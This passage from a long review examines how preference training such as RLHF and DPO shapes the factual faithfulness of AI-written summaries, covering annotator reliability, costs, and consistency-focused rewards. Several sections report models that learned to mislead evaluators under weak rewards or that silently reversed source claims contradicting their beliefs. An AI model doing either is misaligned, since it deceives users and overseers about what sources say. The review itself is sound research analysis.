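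They didn't repeat the human evaluation, so the approval rates in the table are still the only measurements of how people respond to such models. They also didn't rerun the programming experiment, where about a third of the problem descriptions were cut short, or the version with the task-specific reward model. The original researchers told them that withholding the story was deliberate, because real evaluators can't check long texts in the time they have.

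That defence is reasonable for long sources but much weaker for short ones. OpenAI's summarisation reward model was given the whole post, and annotators could read it too, so a more accurate summary could earn a higher score. Annotators who skim a long report are closer to a reward model that is never given the story. They can't penalise most unsupported claims, so stronger training will not remove those claims. When Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on whether the answer was correct, accuracy rose and the remaining errors misled people far less often. The models had therefore learned to mislead because the rewards did not reliably separate correct answers from incorrect ones, not because of the optimisation itself.

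### Newer and larger models

More recent studies mostly examine DPO. In *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (2026), standard DPO often made models less accurate. The hallucination rate rose from 18.2% to 23.8% for Qwen2-7B, from 7.2% to 9.2% for Gemma-2-9B and from 9.8% to 14.2% for Gemma-2-2B. The paper attributes the increases to preference data that rewards fluent, confident answers whether or not they are correct. These rates measure factuality, though, which can move in the opposite direction from factual consistency, as it did for InstructGPT.

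*Emergent Unfaithfulness* (Zahraei, Singh et al., 2026) measured faithfulness in summaries from much larger models, the Tulu 3 and OLMo 3 families. Their developer, the Allen Institute for AI, releases the model at each stage of training. The stages are SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which the reward comes from automatic checks, such as whether the answer to a maths problem is correct.

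The researchers wrote 940 pairs of short documents. The two documents in a pair were identical except for their central claim, which agreed with the model's beliefs in one and contradicted them in the other. For example, one might report that a large study found a vaccine safe, and the other that it found the vaccine dangerous. A faithful summary reports either claim as written, with a separate disclaimer if necessary. The main measure is the percentage of faithful summaries for documents that agree with the model's beliefs minus the percentage for documents that contradict them.

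| Model | Gap after SFT | Gap after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3, 8 billion parameters | 6.3 points | 26.1 points |
| Tulu 3, 70 billion parameters | 4.2 points | 31.2 points |
| OLMo 3, 7 billion parameters | 5.0 points | 11.3 points |

RLVR did not close the gap, which was 23.2 points for the smaller final Tulu 3 model and 31.4 for the larger one.

The errors also became harder to notice after DPO. On safety-related documents that contradicted its beliefs, the larger Tulu model was faithful 90.9% of the time after SFT and 36.3% after DPO. It rarely added a caveat or softened the claim. The share of cases in which it reported the opposite of the document without indicating the change rose from 6.2% to 46.9%.

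These are large intrinsic errors, but they come from a deliberately unusual test. All the models were almost always faithful when they agreed with the document, so the results don't suggest that DPO made them less faithful to ordinary sources. The labels also concern the document's central claim, so a summary that reported the claim correctly but added a leisure centre that wasn't in the document could still count as faithful. A language model assigned the labels, but they closely matched human labels in a check (kappa of 0.952 for faithful against unfaithful).

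The style of the documents also affects the results. Each document presented its claim as the conclusion of a large multi-institution study. When Zahraei and colleagues tested seven models on 328 real posts containing health misinformation, they counted 37% to 46% of the summaries as unfaithful, but silent reversals almost disappeared. Most of the failures softened a claim, for example by replacing "confirmed" with "claims", which some readers would consider a fair way to report a doubtful post.

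Safety training is a plausible cause of the gap, since it discourages models from repeating harmful claims. To test this, the researchers trained 8-billion-parameter models with and without the safety data. Leaving it out made the DPO model 7.5 points more faithful on safety topics but reduced the overall gap only from 21.8 to 20.2 points. Even without safety data, DPO added 11.5 points to the gap left by SFT. Much of the effect therefore came from ordinary training data, perhaps because it strengthened the models' tendency to output claims they classified as true.

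The researchers scored pairs of responses with the Tulu 3 reward model, which gave the faithful response the higher score in 97.4% of pairs on subjective topics and 78.6% on safety topics. These figures are uncertain because a second way of pairing the responses gave a conflicting result. If they are right, they fit the worked example, where the reward favours accuracy but the trained model is less accurate because the reward also favours something that tends to come with errors. The fit is only approximate, since DPO doesn't use the reward model.

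The study doesn't establish how much of this applies to human preferences, because Tulu 3's preference labels come mostly from a language-model judge. It does show that the choice of pairs matters. When the researchers rebuilt the pairs so that faithful summaries of disagreeable documents were preferred, and repeated only the DPO stage, the gap fell from 21.6 to 10.7 points. *TrueBrief* (2026) also made summaries more faithful with DPO, using pairs in which the rejected summary contained planted errors, but the benefit shrank as models got larger.

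## What human preference data costs and how reliable it is

A developer who suspects that annotators are missing errors could buy more judgements or pay for more careful ones. More judgements would average out random mistakes, but not the ones that most annotators share. More careful judgements could reduce both kinds, but they take more time, especially when the sources are long.

### What a comparison costs

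Stiennon and colleagues report that their training set took thousands of hours of annotators' time and a lot of the researchers' time. They recruited annotators through the freelancing site Upwork and two labelling companies, paid them for a training period, and kept those who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough. The researchers then answered questions in a shared chat room, held office hours and sometimes discussed disagreements on video calls. Between 10% and 20% of each annotator's labelling tasks came from a shared pool, so the researchers could compare annotators and show them where they differed. They dismissed the weakest performers.

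*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) reports timings for similar work at OpenAI, done by many of the same annotators. For passages of about 600 tokens, an annotator needed about 2.5 minutes to read the passage and 1.5 minutes to compare two summaries of it. When annotators made three comparisons after a single reading, the average fell to 1.8 minutes per comparison. At these speeds, the 64,832 comparisons in the 2020 study, which used shorter Reddit posts, would have taken between about 1,900 and 4,300 hours. Excluding recruitment, training and the researchers' time, that would cost roughly $29,000 to $65,000 at an assumed wage of $15 an hour, which a large laboratory can easily afford.

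Collecting more of the same kind of data improves a reward model only modestly. When Stiennon and colleagues varied the number of comparisons from 8,000 to 64,000, each doubling raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points. If that trend continued, a gain of five points would take more than 20 times as much data, or about 1.5 million comparisons and at least 45,000 hours of work. Doubling the size of the reward model raised accuracy more, by about 1.8 points. Accuracy here means predicting which summary the annotators chose, so a perfectly accurate model would reproduce their mistakes.

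The money could also pay annotators to write demonstrations, which are summaries for the model to imitate. Wu and colleagues compared demonstrations with comparisons on short passages from books. Reading a passage and writing a summary took about 6.5 minutes, more than three times as long as a comparison. A 6-billion-parameter model trained on 10,000 demonstrations and 10,000 comparisons clearly outperformed one trained on 20,000 demonstrations. With half as much data, the two approaches did about equally well. Comparisons were therefore a better use of annotators' time once the model had learned the basics, but the experiment measured overall quality, so it doesn't establish that they also made the summaries more accurate.

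### Sources too long to read

The books in Wu and colleagues' project averaged more than 100,000 words. An annotator took over 12 hours to read one and about an hour more to summarise it. In the time needed for 100,000 of the project's short tasks, annotators could have covered at most 2,000 books.

To avoid this, the researchers split each book into about 200 passages and had a model summarise each one. They then joined these summaries in groups of 10 to 13, had the model summarise each group, and repeated this until one summary covered the whole book. Annotators compared summaries at different levels but read only the text the model had just summarised, so a judgement took minutes instead of hours.

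This saving makes unfaithful summaries harder to catch. Above the lowest level, annotators check a summary against other model-written summaries instead of the book, so if a passage summary contains an invented event, a chapter summary that repeats it counts as accurate. Even at the lowest level, a passage can mislead without its context. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for a character's hand, and the wider chapter shows that he wants a dance. The model, which had only the passage, summarised this as a marriage proposal, and an annotator with the same passage might have accepted it. Wu and colleagues would have liked annotators to consult the original text when needed, but decided against it because it would complicate both the software and the task. They also found that annotators agreed less with each other when working from less coherent summaries.

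Evaluating the finished summaries still required full readings. Two annotators read each of 40 newly published books, which comes to at least 960 hours of reading. They agreed nearly 80% of the time about which of the model's summaries were better. Their most common complaint was that the model confused characters and attributed actions to the wrong people.

Many practical uses involve documents longer than a Reddit post but shorter than a novel. At the reading speed that Wu and colleagues measured, one of the 32,000-token articles on Vectara's leaderboard would take over two hours to read. If this required a specialist who charged $100 an hour (an assumed rate), one reading would cost more than $200, and reading 10,000 such documents would cost more than $2 million. An annotator can make several comparisons after one reading, but then the dataset covers fewer documents for the same number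 of judgements. Annotators paid for only a few minutes per comparison would skim the documents before judging the summaries.

### How often annotators agree

For most of their data, Stiennon and colleagues had no independent record of which summary was better, so they judged the quality of the labels by how often people agreed. On pairs of summaries from one of their supervised models, annotators chose the same summary as a researcher 77% of the time, while two researchers agreed 73% of the time. The standard errors are two and four points, so the gap doesn't show that annotators understood the task better than researchers did. Across the whole training set, estimated agreement between annotators and researchers was 73%. All these rates exclude cases where someone had no preference, which makes agreement look somewhat higher than it was.

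When the researchers discussed comparisons with each other, their agreement rose to about 95%. Many of the original disagreements may have arisen because one person had overlooked something, rather than because their tastes differed. But people also give way to persuasive colleagues, and agreement reached that way is weak evidence of who was right. Discussion is expensive too, because at least two people have to talk through each label.

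Annotators also agreed less often as the models improved. Two annotators agreed 71% of the time on pairs of summaries from the larger supervised model, but 60% on pairs from the larger preference-trained model (standard error about six points). The better model's summaries were probably closer in quality, and so harder to tell apart. A project that keeps collecting comparisons from its latest model will therefore tend to get less reliable labels for the same money.

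### Random mistakes and shared mistakes

The agreement rate can be turned into an estimate of how often a single annotator is right. Suppose every pair has a better summary, each annotator picks it with probability p, and annotators make mistakes independently. Two annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

p² + (1 − p)² = 0.73,

which gives p ≈ 0.84. With three annotators, the majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

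p³ + 3p²(1 − p) ≈ 0.93.

Having three people judge each pair would thus cut the share of wrong labels from 16% to 7%, at three times the cost.

The data fit this calculation fairly well. On the comparisons that enough people had judged, taking the majority vote of three annotators raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%. The formula predicts 78% if annotators and researchers are equally accurate and make independent mistakes. The improvement is also evidence against another explanation for the 73%, that everyone agrees on the 46% of pairs that are easy and guesses at random on the rest, because voting would not raise agreement in that case.

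Stiennon and colleagues collected only one label for most pairs, to cover more pairs. This is reasonable if labeling mistakes are random, because a reward model learns from many similar pairs. Random mistakes shrink the score difference it learns between two summaries but don't reverse it.

Shared mistakes can reverse the difference. Suppose 70% of annotators in the swimming-pool example overlook the invented leisure centre and choose Summary B, while the 30% who notice it choose Summary A. The table compares this pair with an ordinary one, on which each annotator is right 84% of the time.

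| Annotators per pair | Right label, ordinary pair | Right label, swimming-pool pair |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 30% |
| 3 | 93% | 22% |
| 5 | 97% | 16% |

Voting makes the swimming-pool label worse because it amplifies the majority's choice, which here is the wrong summary, B. It would also widen B's lead in the reward model's scores. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, B would score about 0.85 points higher than A with single labels and about 1.3 points higher with majority labels from three annotators.

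This would not show up in the overall agreement rate. If one pair in ten were like the swimming-pool pair and annotators were right 85% of the time on the others, two annotators would still agree 73% of the time. A mistake that more annotators share can even make the data look more reliable. If 90% of annotators overlooked the leisure centre, any two of them would agree on that pair 82% of the time, well above the average for OpenAI's training set.

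A majority of annotators can also choose the less accurate summary because they value something else more. Stiennon and colleagues give the example of a post by a bride-to-be whose mother left when she was 14. She worries that she will cry while trying on wedding dresses and offend her future mother-in-law. One summary said that she had doubts about trying on dresses and about her bridal party, which the researchers considered inaccurate because she never says she doubts whether to try on dresses. The other was accurate but mentioned only the fear of crying and giving offence, leaving out much of the post. Four of seven annotators chose the inaccurate summary, though they may have missed the inaccuracy. The researchers picked this case from ten close ones to illustrate the conflict between accuracy and coverage, so it doesn't indicate how often majorities choose this way.

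Direct evidence that annotators share mistakes comes from another kind of labelling. In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026), people and language models classified conversations by type of harm, using detailed written definitions. The researchers examined all 91 cases in which the majority of the human annotators disagreed with the majority of the models, and found two recurring human errors that majority voting had not removed. Annotators treated the categories as mutually exclusive when several could apply at once, and they flagged conversations that sounded harmful without working through the definition. The three models were unanimous more often than three people were, but models can share mistakes too, so their agreement doesn't prove that they were right.

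Checking for errors by comparing annotators with one another therefore has a serious weakness. An annotator who reads every clause will disagree with most colleagues on the pairs where those colleagues missed something, so a project that drops annotators for low agreement could lose its best checkers. Comparing annotators with researchers is safer, provided the researchers read more carefully. Testing annotators on a small set of summaries with known errors would be better still, because the result doesn't depend on whether people agree.

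### Does filtering improve the data?

Stiennon and colleagues found that removing doubtful data generally made their reward models worse. Comparisons that annotators had marked as low-confidence were less useful for training than the others, but including them was still better than leaving them out. Excluding annotators who agreed less with the others didn't help either. These results would make sense if most mistakes were random, since random mistakes cancel out better in a larger dataset.

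Gooding and Mansoor tested the effect of agreement more directly in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), using the same Reddit comparisons. They built four training sets, each with 2,000 pairs that more than one annotator had judged. One set had the highest agreement, one had the lowest, one had a spread of agreement levels like the original data's, and one was a random sample. They then trained a 13-billion-parameter reward model on each set and tested it on 1,267 other comparisons.

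The reward model trained on pairs with a range of agreement levels predicted annotators' choices best, and the one trained on low-agreement pairs was clearly the worst. Gooding and Mansoor argue that people agree most when one summary is obviously better, so a model trained only on such pairs may learn superficial differences. Training on harder pairs helps a model learn finer distinctions, as long as the labels aren't mostly noise.

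The results were quite different for factual consistency. Gooding and Mansoor compared the reward models' scores with expert ratings of news summaries, using Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. The table shows the correlations for two of the four qualities the experts rated, using the most accurate version of each reward model.

| Training pairs | Correlation with consistency | Correlation with relevance |
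|---|---|---|
| Highest agreement | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| Random sample | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| Spread of agreement levels | 0.35 | 0.74 |
| Lowest agreement | 0.29 | 0.09 |

The reward model that best predicted annotators' choices tracked the selection of important content well but factual consistency poorly. On consistency, it did worse than two versions of ROUGE, which scored 0.53 and 0.59. Developers usually choose between reward models by their accuracy on held-out preferences, which here would have led them to pick a model that tracked consistency poorly.

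This may be partly an accident of sampling. Gooding and Mansoor acknowledge that the random sample had nearly the same distribution of agreement as the set with a deliberate spread, yet the models trained on them had correlations with consistency of 0.69 and 0.35. Agreement levels can hardly explain that gap, so the choice of 2,000 pairs or chance in training must matter a good deal. Repeating the experiment with several samples of each kind would show whether training on high-agreement pairs really does make a reward model's scores correlate better with consistency. It might do so because people agree about a factual error when it is obvious, but then the model would mainly learn to penalise obvious errors.

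Gooding and Mansoor also used the reward models to train a small summarisation model. The set with a spread of agreement levels again gave the best results and the low-agreement set the worst. However, they measured only ROUGE, so the study does not show which set would have produced the most faithful summaries.

More recent work on general-purpose data suggests that filtering can sometimes help. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, checked five public preference datasets with an independent reward model. In four of them, the model gave the response marked as better a higher score in only 70% to 80% of pairs. The researchers then used these scores and other signs of quality to select pairs from all five datasets. The resulting mixture was 30% smaller than the best existing dataset and gave better results on key benchmarks, though none of these tested whether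 summaries were faithful. The datasets contain AI labels as well as human ones, and a reward model trained on preference data may share the labellers' biases. If both favoured confidently stated fabrications, the filter would keep them.

Removing unreliable annotators can also change the overall verdict when they lean in one direction. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026), removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. If these annotators had been answering at random around the same average as everyone else, removing them would have changed the average much less.

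These were judgements about harm, and the effect may be smaller for summaries. People can reasonably disagree about what counts as harmful, but whether the swimming-pool article mentions a leisure centre is a matter of fact. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that annotators probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better. They also point out that consistency checks can't detect an annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative", and so answers a different question from the one the researchers intended. Someone who always takes "the better summary" to mean "the more detailed summary" would pass the same checks.

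### Annotators who use language models

The voting calculation assumes that annotators work independently, which has become harder to guarantee. For *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West paid Mechanical Turk workers $1 each to summarise abstracts from a medical journal in about 100 words, a task they expected to take about four minutes. They estimate that workers used a language model for 33% to 46% of the summaries.

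The researchers trained a classifier to distinguish summaries that people had written for an earlier study from ones that ChatGPT wrote for the same abstracts. It was 97% accurate even on abstracts that were not in its training data. It classified 21 of the 46 new summaries as machine-written at the usual threshold and 15 at a much stricter one. The researchers also recorded keystrokes, which showed that workers had typed five of the summaries without pasting anything. The classifier correctly labeled all five as human-written. Most of the summaries it flagged consisted of pasted text that had little overlap with the abstract, which suggests that the workers had copied it from somewhere else.

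The study covered so few summaries that the 95% confidence intervals for its two estimates are wide, from 20% to 45% and from 31% to 61%. It also dates from June 2023, and its workers wrote summaries, which takes longer than choosing between them and so gives workers more reason to take a shortcut. OpenAI collected its 2020 comparisons before ChatGPT existed, so this problem is unlikely to affect them.

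With newer preference data, there is a real risk that annotators paste the article and both summaries into a chatbot and ask which summary is better. This is much harder to detect than pasted chatbot text because the annotator submits only a click. The chatbot might notice some errors that a hurried reader would miss. But if several annotators consult the same model, they will tend to make the same mistakes and agree more often, and the developer will be paying several people for the same model's opinion.

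## Whether preference data built around factual consistency works better

A developer can keep the same preference training method but choose pairs and labels so that the preferred summary is the more faithful one, instead of relying on overall judgements. In the swimming-pool example, the ideal pair would be Summary B with and without its clause about the leisure centre, with the shorter version labelled as preferred.

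DPO suits such a pair well. The log-probability that a model gives a summary is a sum over its tokens, each predicted from the ones before it. The two versions of B are identical up to the words "on repairs", so everything up to that point adds the same amount to both sides of the DPO comparison and cancels out. Training therefore shifts probability from going on to mention a leisure centre to ending the sentence there. The risk is that the model may learn to stop early in general.

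The hard part is telling which summary is more faithful without paying someone to read the source carefully. Researchers have based the label on a rule about how the model picks its words, on automatic metrics, on language-model judges, and on errors that people corrected or developers inserted on purpose.

### Preferring the most probable summary

The easiest way to label preference pairs uses no judge. Beam search tends to produce more faithful summaries than random sampling. In *Model-based Preference Optimization in Abstractive Summarization without Human Feedback*, Choi, Chae and colleagues (2024) therefore had a model write one summary with each method and always labelled the beam-search summary as better. They trained the model on these pairs with DPO and called the method model-based preference optimisation (MPO).

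They compared MPO with training on the human preferences that Stiennon and colleagues collected. All the models in the table are versions of GPT-J and summarise TL;DR posts with beam search.

| Training | AlignScore | FactCC |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 89.2 | 64.2 |
| Human preferences, PPO | 83.1 | 54.4 |
| Human preferences, DPO | 88.1 | 61.7 |
| MPO | 91.6 | 72.1 |

MPO scored highest on both metrics. The two models trained on human preferences, PPO and DPO, used the same collection of comparisons, but PPO lowered AlignScore by six points and DPO by only one. Much of PPO's drop therefore seems to come from the training method or its settings rather than from the labels. The FactCC figures need some caution, because Ye and colleagues got 34.1 instead of 54.4 when they tested the same publicly released PPO model on TL;DR.

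The gains were smaller for some other models. On TL;DR, MPO raised AlignScore by 4.3 points for Mistral 7B but by only 0.4 for Llama 2 7B. On XSum, the gains for the three larger models ranged from 1.3 to 2.3 points.

GPT-3.5, judging overall quality, preferred MPO's beam-search summaries to the supervised model's 59% of the time, but preferred them to those of the model trained with DPO on human preferences only 47% of the time. In a human evaluation of 100 pairs, people chose MPO's summary over that DPO model's 51% of the time. This is weak evidence about which model people prefer, because Choi and colleagues picked the pairs so that AlignScore scored MPO's summary higher in half of them and DPO's higher in the other half. People chose MPO's summary in 70% of the first group and 32% of the second, so they agreed with AlignScore in 69 of the 100 pairs. If pairs of the first kind were twice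 as common as the second in practice, MPO would win about 57% of all such pairs.

MPO's rejected summaries are also very easy to recognise. Choi and colleagues sampled the ones from GPT-J with so much randomness that these scored only 24.7 on AlignScore. A model can learn to avoid such text without learning anything about plausible but invented claims. When they reversed the labels, so that training favoured the highly random summaries, AlignScore fell only to 87.6.

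Ye and colleagues had mixed results with the same rule. It raised AlignScore for BART and GPT-J on TL;DR, but lowered it for LLaMA-3.2 by 6.3 points on XSum and 5.0 on TL;DR. However, they tested the rule on pairs it was not designed for. Their rejected summaries came from the runner-up in the beam search or from greedy decoding, so the two summaries in a pair were nearly identical. Choi and colleagues had already found that GPT-J's AlignScore fell from 89.2 to 52.0 when greedy summaries were used as the rejected ones.

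The rule has two problems when the paired summaries are nearly identical. Beam search is more faithful on average, but when its output differs from greedy decoding by only a few words, the greedy summary may well be the accurate one, so many labels are wrong. DPO's objective also depends only on the gap between the two summaries' likelihoods, so a model can satisfy it by making both less likely, as long as the rejected one falls further. LLaMA's losses are good evidence against applying the rule to such pairs, but only weak evidence against MPO as its inventors used it.

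### Two metrics that have to agree

Ye and colleagues wanted close pairs because such pairs isolate factual differences, so they needed a better way to label the pairs. Their method has four steps.

1. The model writes two similar summaries of each source, either the top two results of a beam search or the beam-search and greedy summaries.
2. Two automatic metrics score both summaries against the source. SBERTScore turns sentences into vectors and measures how close each summary sentence is to the most similar source sentence. SummaC is an entailment metric that works sentence by sentence.
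3. Each metric votes for the summary it scores higher, and the researchers drop the pair if the votes differ.
4. The model trains on the remaining pairs with DPO.

Turning scores into votes avoids deciding how many points on one metric are worth a point on the other. In a check of 1,000 pairs, the metrics disagreed on 27% to 37%, depending on the model and dataset. The agreement formula for annotators gives an estimate of how well the filter could work. If two metrics make independent mistakes and agree on 70% of pairs, each is right about 82% of the time, and when they agree, they are right about 95% of the time. As with annotators, the filter doesn't catch mistakes that both metrics make. For example, both could give too high a score to a summary with an invented detail that sounds like the rest of the article.

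The filter helped in 11 of the 16 settings that Ye and colleagues tried. It made a large difference for BART on XSum, where, with pairs taken from the top two beam-search results, AlignScore was 86.6 with the filter and 78.5 without it. The filter hurt in the other five settings, which all used BART or GPT-J, mostly on TL;DR.

The table shows AlignScore before and after training with the full method.

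| Model | XSum | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| BART | 61.9 → 86.6 | 84.9 → 94.2 |
| GPT-J | 59.7 → 75.8 | 89.6 → 93.8 |
| LLaMA-3.2 | 86.1 → 88.7 | 91.4 → 93.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled, 7 billion parameters) | 82.5 → 83.2 | 89.1 → 90.9 |

FactCC also rose for every model on both datasets. On TL;DR, where RLHF on overall preferences had lowered AlignScore, this method raised it.

One comparison separates the effect of the labels from that of the pairs. For BART on XSum, the researchers paired beam-search summaries with greedy ones. AlignScore fell to 36.3 when the beam-search summary was always labelled as the better one, and rose to 86.1 when the labels came from the metrics. With the metrics' labels, close pairs were also more useful than distant ones, since AlignScore reached only 72.0 when the rejected summary came from random sampling. MPO had reached 66.4 with distant pairs of the same kind.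 This is the fairest comparison between the two methods, and the gap is much smaller than in the main results, where the scores were 86.6 and 62.0.

The newer models gained far less, and DeepSeek's gain on XSum is too small to matter much. Ye and colleagues suspect that the labels were poorly suited to a reasoning model because they were based only on the final summary, not on mistakes in the reasoning before it. LLaMA had less room to improve than the older models, but DeepSeek started below LLaMA and still gained less.

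The trade-off looks worse for the newer models when ChatGPT judges overall quality. On TL;DR, it usually preferred RLHF summaries to the consistency-trained ones. On XSum, it preferred BART's new summaries to the old ones 51% of the time, but DeepSeek's only 39% of the time. DeepSeek therefore gained less than a point of AlignScore while its overall quality fell in ChatGPT's judgment. ChatGPT favoured detail even though its instructions asked for summaries without unimportant detail, so a reader who wanted a short summary might have chosen differently.

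Nobody checked these summaries by hand, and the training metric, SummaC, relies on entailment classifiers, as do the test metrics, AlignScore and FactCC. If these classifiers miss the same kinds of errors, training against SummaC can add such errors to the summaries while raising all three scores. Using different metrics for training and testing reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

### An entailment classifier as the reward

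Roit, Ferret and colleagues at Google (2023) measured how much an entailment classifier misses. In *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, they replaced the usual reward model with a classifier that estimates the probability p that the article entails the summary. The reward is log p, combined with a KL penalty.

This reward gives the formula for the optimal model an especially simple form. Since exp(log p / β) equals p^(1/β),

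π*(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · p^(1/β).

Roit and colleagues tried two settings, which correspond to β = 1/9 and β = 1/4. With the weaker penalty (β = 1/9), the optimal model multiplies the probability of each summary by p⁹. A summary that the classifier gives p = 0.5 becomes about 500 times less likely relative to one with p = 1. With β = 1/4, it becomes only 16 times less likely. But a summary with invented content that the classifier gives p = 0.99 loses less than a tenth of its probability, even with β = 1/9.

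Eleven trained raters judged summaries of 100 XSum articles, with three raters for each summary. They answered yes or no to questions about four qualities, under instructions to answer no for any slight fault. The summaries came from the largest models, which had 11 billion parameters.

| Training | Attributable to the article | Salient | Concise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 27.3% | 61.6% | 35.0% |
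| Supervised, on references that pass the classifier | 31.3% | 61.3% | 34.3% |
| Entailment reward, β = 1/4 | 39.0% | 70.6% | 45.3% |
| Entailment reward, β = 1/9 | 56.6% | 78.0% | 61.0% |

Attribution, which here means factual consistency, roughly doubled. The 95% margins are about five points either way, so chance can't explain the result. Stronger training also worked better than weaker training, as the earlier worked example predicts when the reward penalises errors. But the two versions also differed in sampling randomness, so β may not explain the whole difference. Removing unfaithful reference summaries from the supervised data, which shrank the training set by 40%, improved attribution much less.

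This is the best evidence that a reward for consistency can work, because human raters confirmed the improvement and also found the summaries more salient and concise. It also shows that the training metric can overstate the improvement. On the full test set, the classifier used in training classified 36.1% of the supervised model's summaries as unfaithful, and 5.3% after training, a cut of about 85%. The raters found a cut of about 40%, from 73% to 43%.

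By majority vote, 39 of the 100 summaries from the most faithful model were still unfaithful, although metrics alone would have made the problem look nearly solved. Of those 39, 28 contained a small addition such as a name, number, place or job title. One summary described Kevin O'Malley as the Irish Ambassador, though the article never mentioned his job. The classifier accepted most of these additions, perhaps because it had learned some of the same facts. Peisakhovsky and colleagues later found the same weakness in language models used to detect errors.

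Roit and colleagues also trained a model on TL;DR and compared its summaries with those OpenAI had published from its 2020 project. Their classifier labeled as factually consistent 94.1% of summaries from Google's supervised model, 94.6% of OpenAI's and 99.4% of those from the model trained with the entailment reward. The last figure is inflated because that model was trained against the same classifier. On a separate question-answering metric, the entailment-trained model led by about three points, while OpenAI's model and Google's supervised one were level. OpenAI's model, which was trained on human preferences, produced summaries about a third longer than the supervised model's but about as faithful by these measures.

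### Labels from language models

A language-model judge can read a source in seconds and follow detailed instructions. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) tested whether its labels could replace human ones. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) works like RLHF, except that a language model chooses the better output. They used a large version of Google's PaLM 2 to relabel OpenAI's TL;DR comparisons and trained a much smaller version on the new labels.

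People preferred the RLAIF summaries to the supervised model's 71% of the time, and the RLHF summaries 73% of the time. Much of this advantage came from length. After a statistical correction for length, the figures fell to 59% and 61%. In direct comparisons, people chose RLAIF and RLHF summaries equally often.

Lee and colleagues estimated that an AI label costs $0.06 and a human label $0.67. The AI figure assumes GPT-4's 2023 prices and two queries per pair, with the order of the summaries swapped. They used two queries because even the large PaLM 2 model chose the same position both times in 18% of pairs. The human figure is based on a commercial labelling service's rates and excludes the cost of training annotators.

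These labels were cheap, but they were still overall judgements. The judge was prompted to consider coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality together, so there is no particular reason to expect more faithful summaries. Lee and colleagues noticed that RLHF sometimes hallucinated where RLAIF did not. One RLHF summary, for example, gave a poster's age as 20 although the post never mentioned it. But when people rated 70 examples for accuracy, coverage and coherence, the differences were not statistically significant. RLAIF also made things up. Several of its summaries ended with "How do I get over this?", which the poster had not asked. Lee and colleagues discuss this as a problem of repeated phrases, but it is also an extrinsic hallucination, and it resembles the made-up requests for advice that OpenAI's smaller reward model scored wrongly.

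Song, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Summarize from LLM-generated Feedback*, asked what kind of AI feedback works best. They had 13 models summarise 14,000 documents, including news, medical papers, government reports and meetings. Language models then scored the summaries in four ways:

- one overall score from Llama 3 8B, a fairly weak judge;
- one overall score from the much larger Llama 3 70B;
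- separate scores from the larger model for faithfulness, completeness and conciseness;
- detailed checks by the larger model, which judged each sentence for faithfulness and looked for each key fact from a reference summary.

For each kind of feedback, the researchers built about 92,000 pairs of summaries with clearly different scores and trained Llama 3 8B on them with DPO. People then checked each model's summaries of 70 documents. In the table, completeness is the share of key facts that a summary covers, and conciseness is the share of its sentences that convey a key fact.

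| Feedback | Faithful sentences | Completeness | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.2% | 63.6% | 78.4% |
| Overall score, weak judge | 86.8% | 66.9% | 82.6% |
| Overall score, strong judge | 94.7% | 67.5% | 84.0% |
| Three scores, strong judge | 92.5% | 66.4% | 86.9% |
| Detailed checks, strong judge | 98.0% | 69.7% | 95.9% |

Training on the weak judge's labels made the model less faithful but improved the other two qualities, which is the pattern critics of human preference data fear. The strong judge's overall score raised faithfulness, so a single score can be enough if whoever gives it notices errors. Asking for three separate scores did not raise faithfulness further. Faithfulness did rise further when the judge had to check every sentence, and the share of unfaithful sentences fell from about 10% to 2%. The trained model outperformed the untrained Llama 3 70B, which is nearly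 ten times its size, on all three measures.

Detailed checking may have helped partly by changing which summaries were in the pairs. With three broad scores, 81% of the rejected summaries came from older, weaker systems such as BART, so the model could learn to avoid their general style. With detailed checks, 31% did, and most came from modern language models, so those pairs probably contained subtler errors. Song and colleagues didn't test the detailed checks separately from the change in which summaries were rejected.

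Llama 3 70B supplied the feedback and also scored the results in the automatic evaluations, which covered 1,400 documents. The human check is important for that reason, and the human evaluators ranked the four kinds of feedback in nearly the same order.

Good labels did not always make summaries more faithful. In the automatic evaluation, DPO with the detailed feedback raised faithfulness from 86.4% to 93.1%, but PPO with the same feedback lowered it to 84.2%. Song and colleagues blame the extra reward model that PPO needs, which had trouble predicting the detailed scores. KTO, a method that learns from separate good and bad examples instead of pairs, lowered faithfulness to 80.9% but made the summaries much more concise. The labels averaged three qualities into one score, and KTO apparently improved mainly the weakest.

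The work also suggests that fairly little data is enough. Faithfulness reached 91.4% with 13,000 pairs and stopped improving after about 23,000. Equally detailed human labels would be expensive. Song and colleagues mention an earlier project that paid more than $30,000, or about $15 per summary, to have people assess 2,025 summaries on the same three qualities.

### Corrected and planted errors

People can also create the ideal pair by correcting a summary. *On Improving Summarization Factual Consistency from Natural Language Feedback* (Liu, Deb and colleagues, 2022) describes DeFacto, a dataset of such corrections. Crowdworkers read a BBC article from XSum and a summary of it by the model PEGASUS. If they found an error, they explained it, picked a sentence from the article as evidence, wrote an instruction for fixing the error, and corrected the summary with as few edits as possible. In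 one example, the annotator deleted the programme name *Planet Earth II* from the summary because the article didn't mention it.

The workers found errors in 71% of the 2,561 summaries. Their edits raised the average score on DAE, an automatic consistency metric, from 0.69 to 0.90. The original reference summaries scored 0.62.

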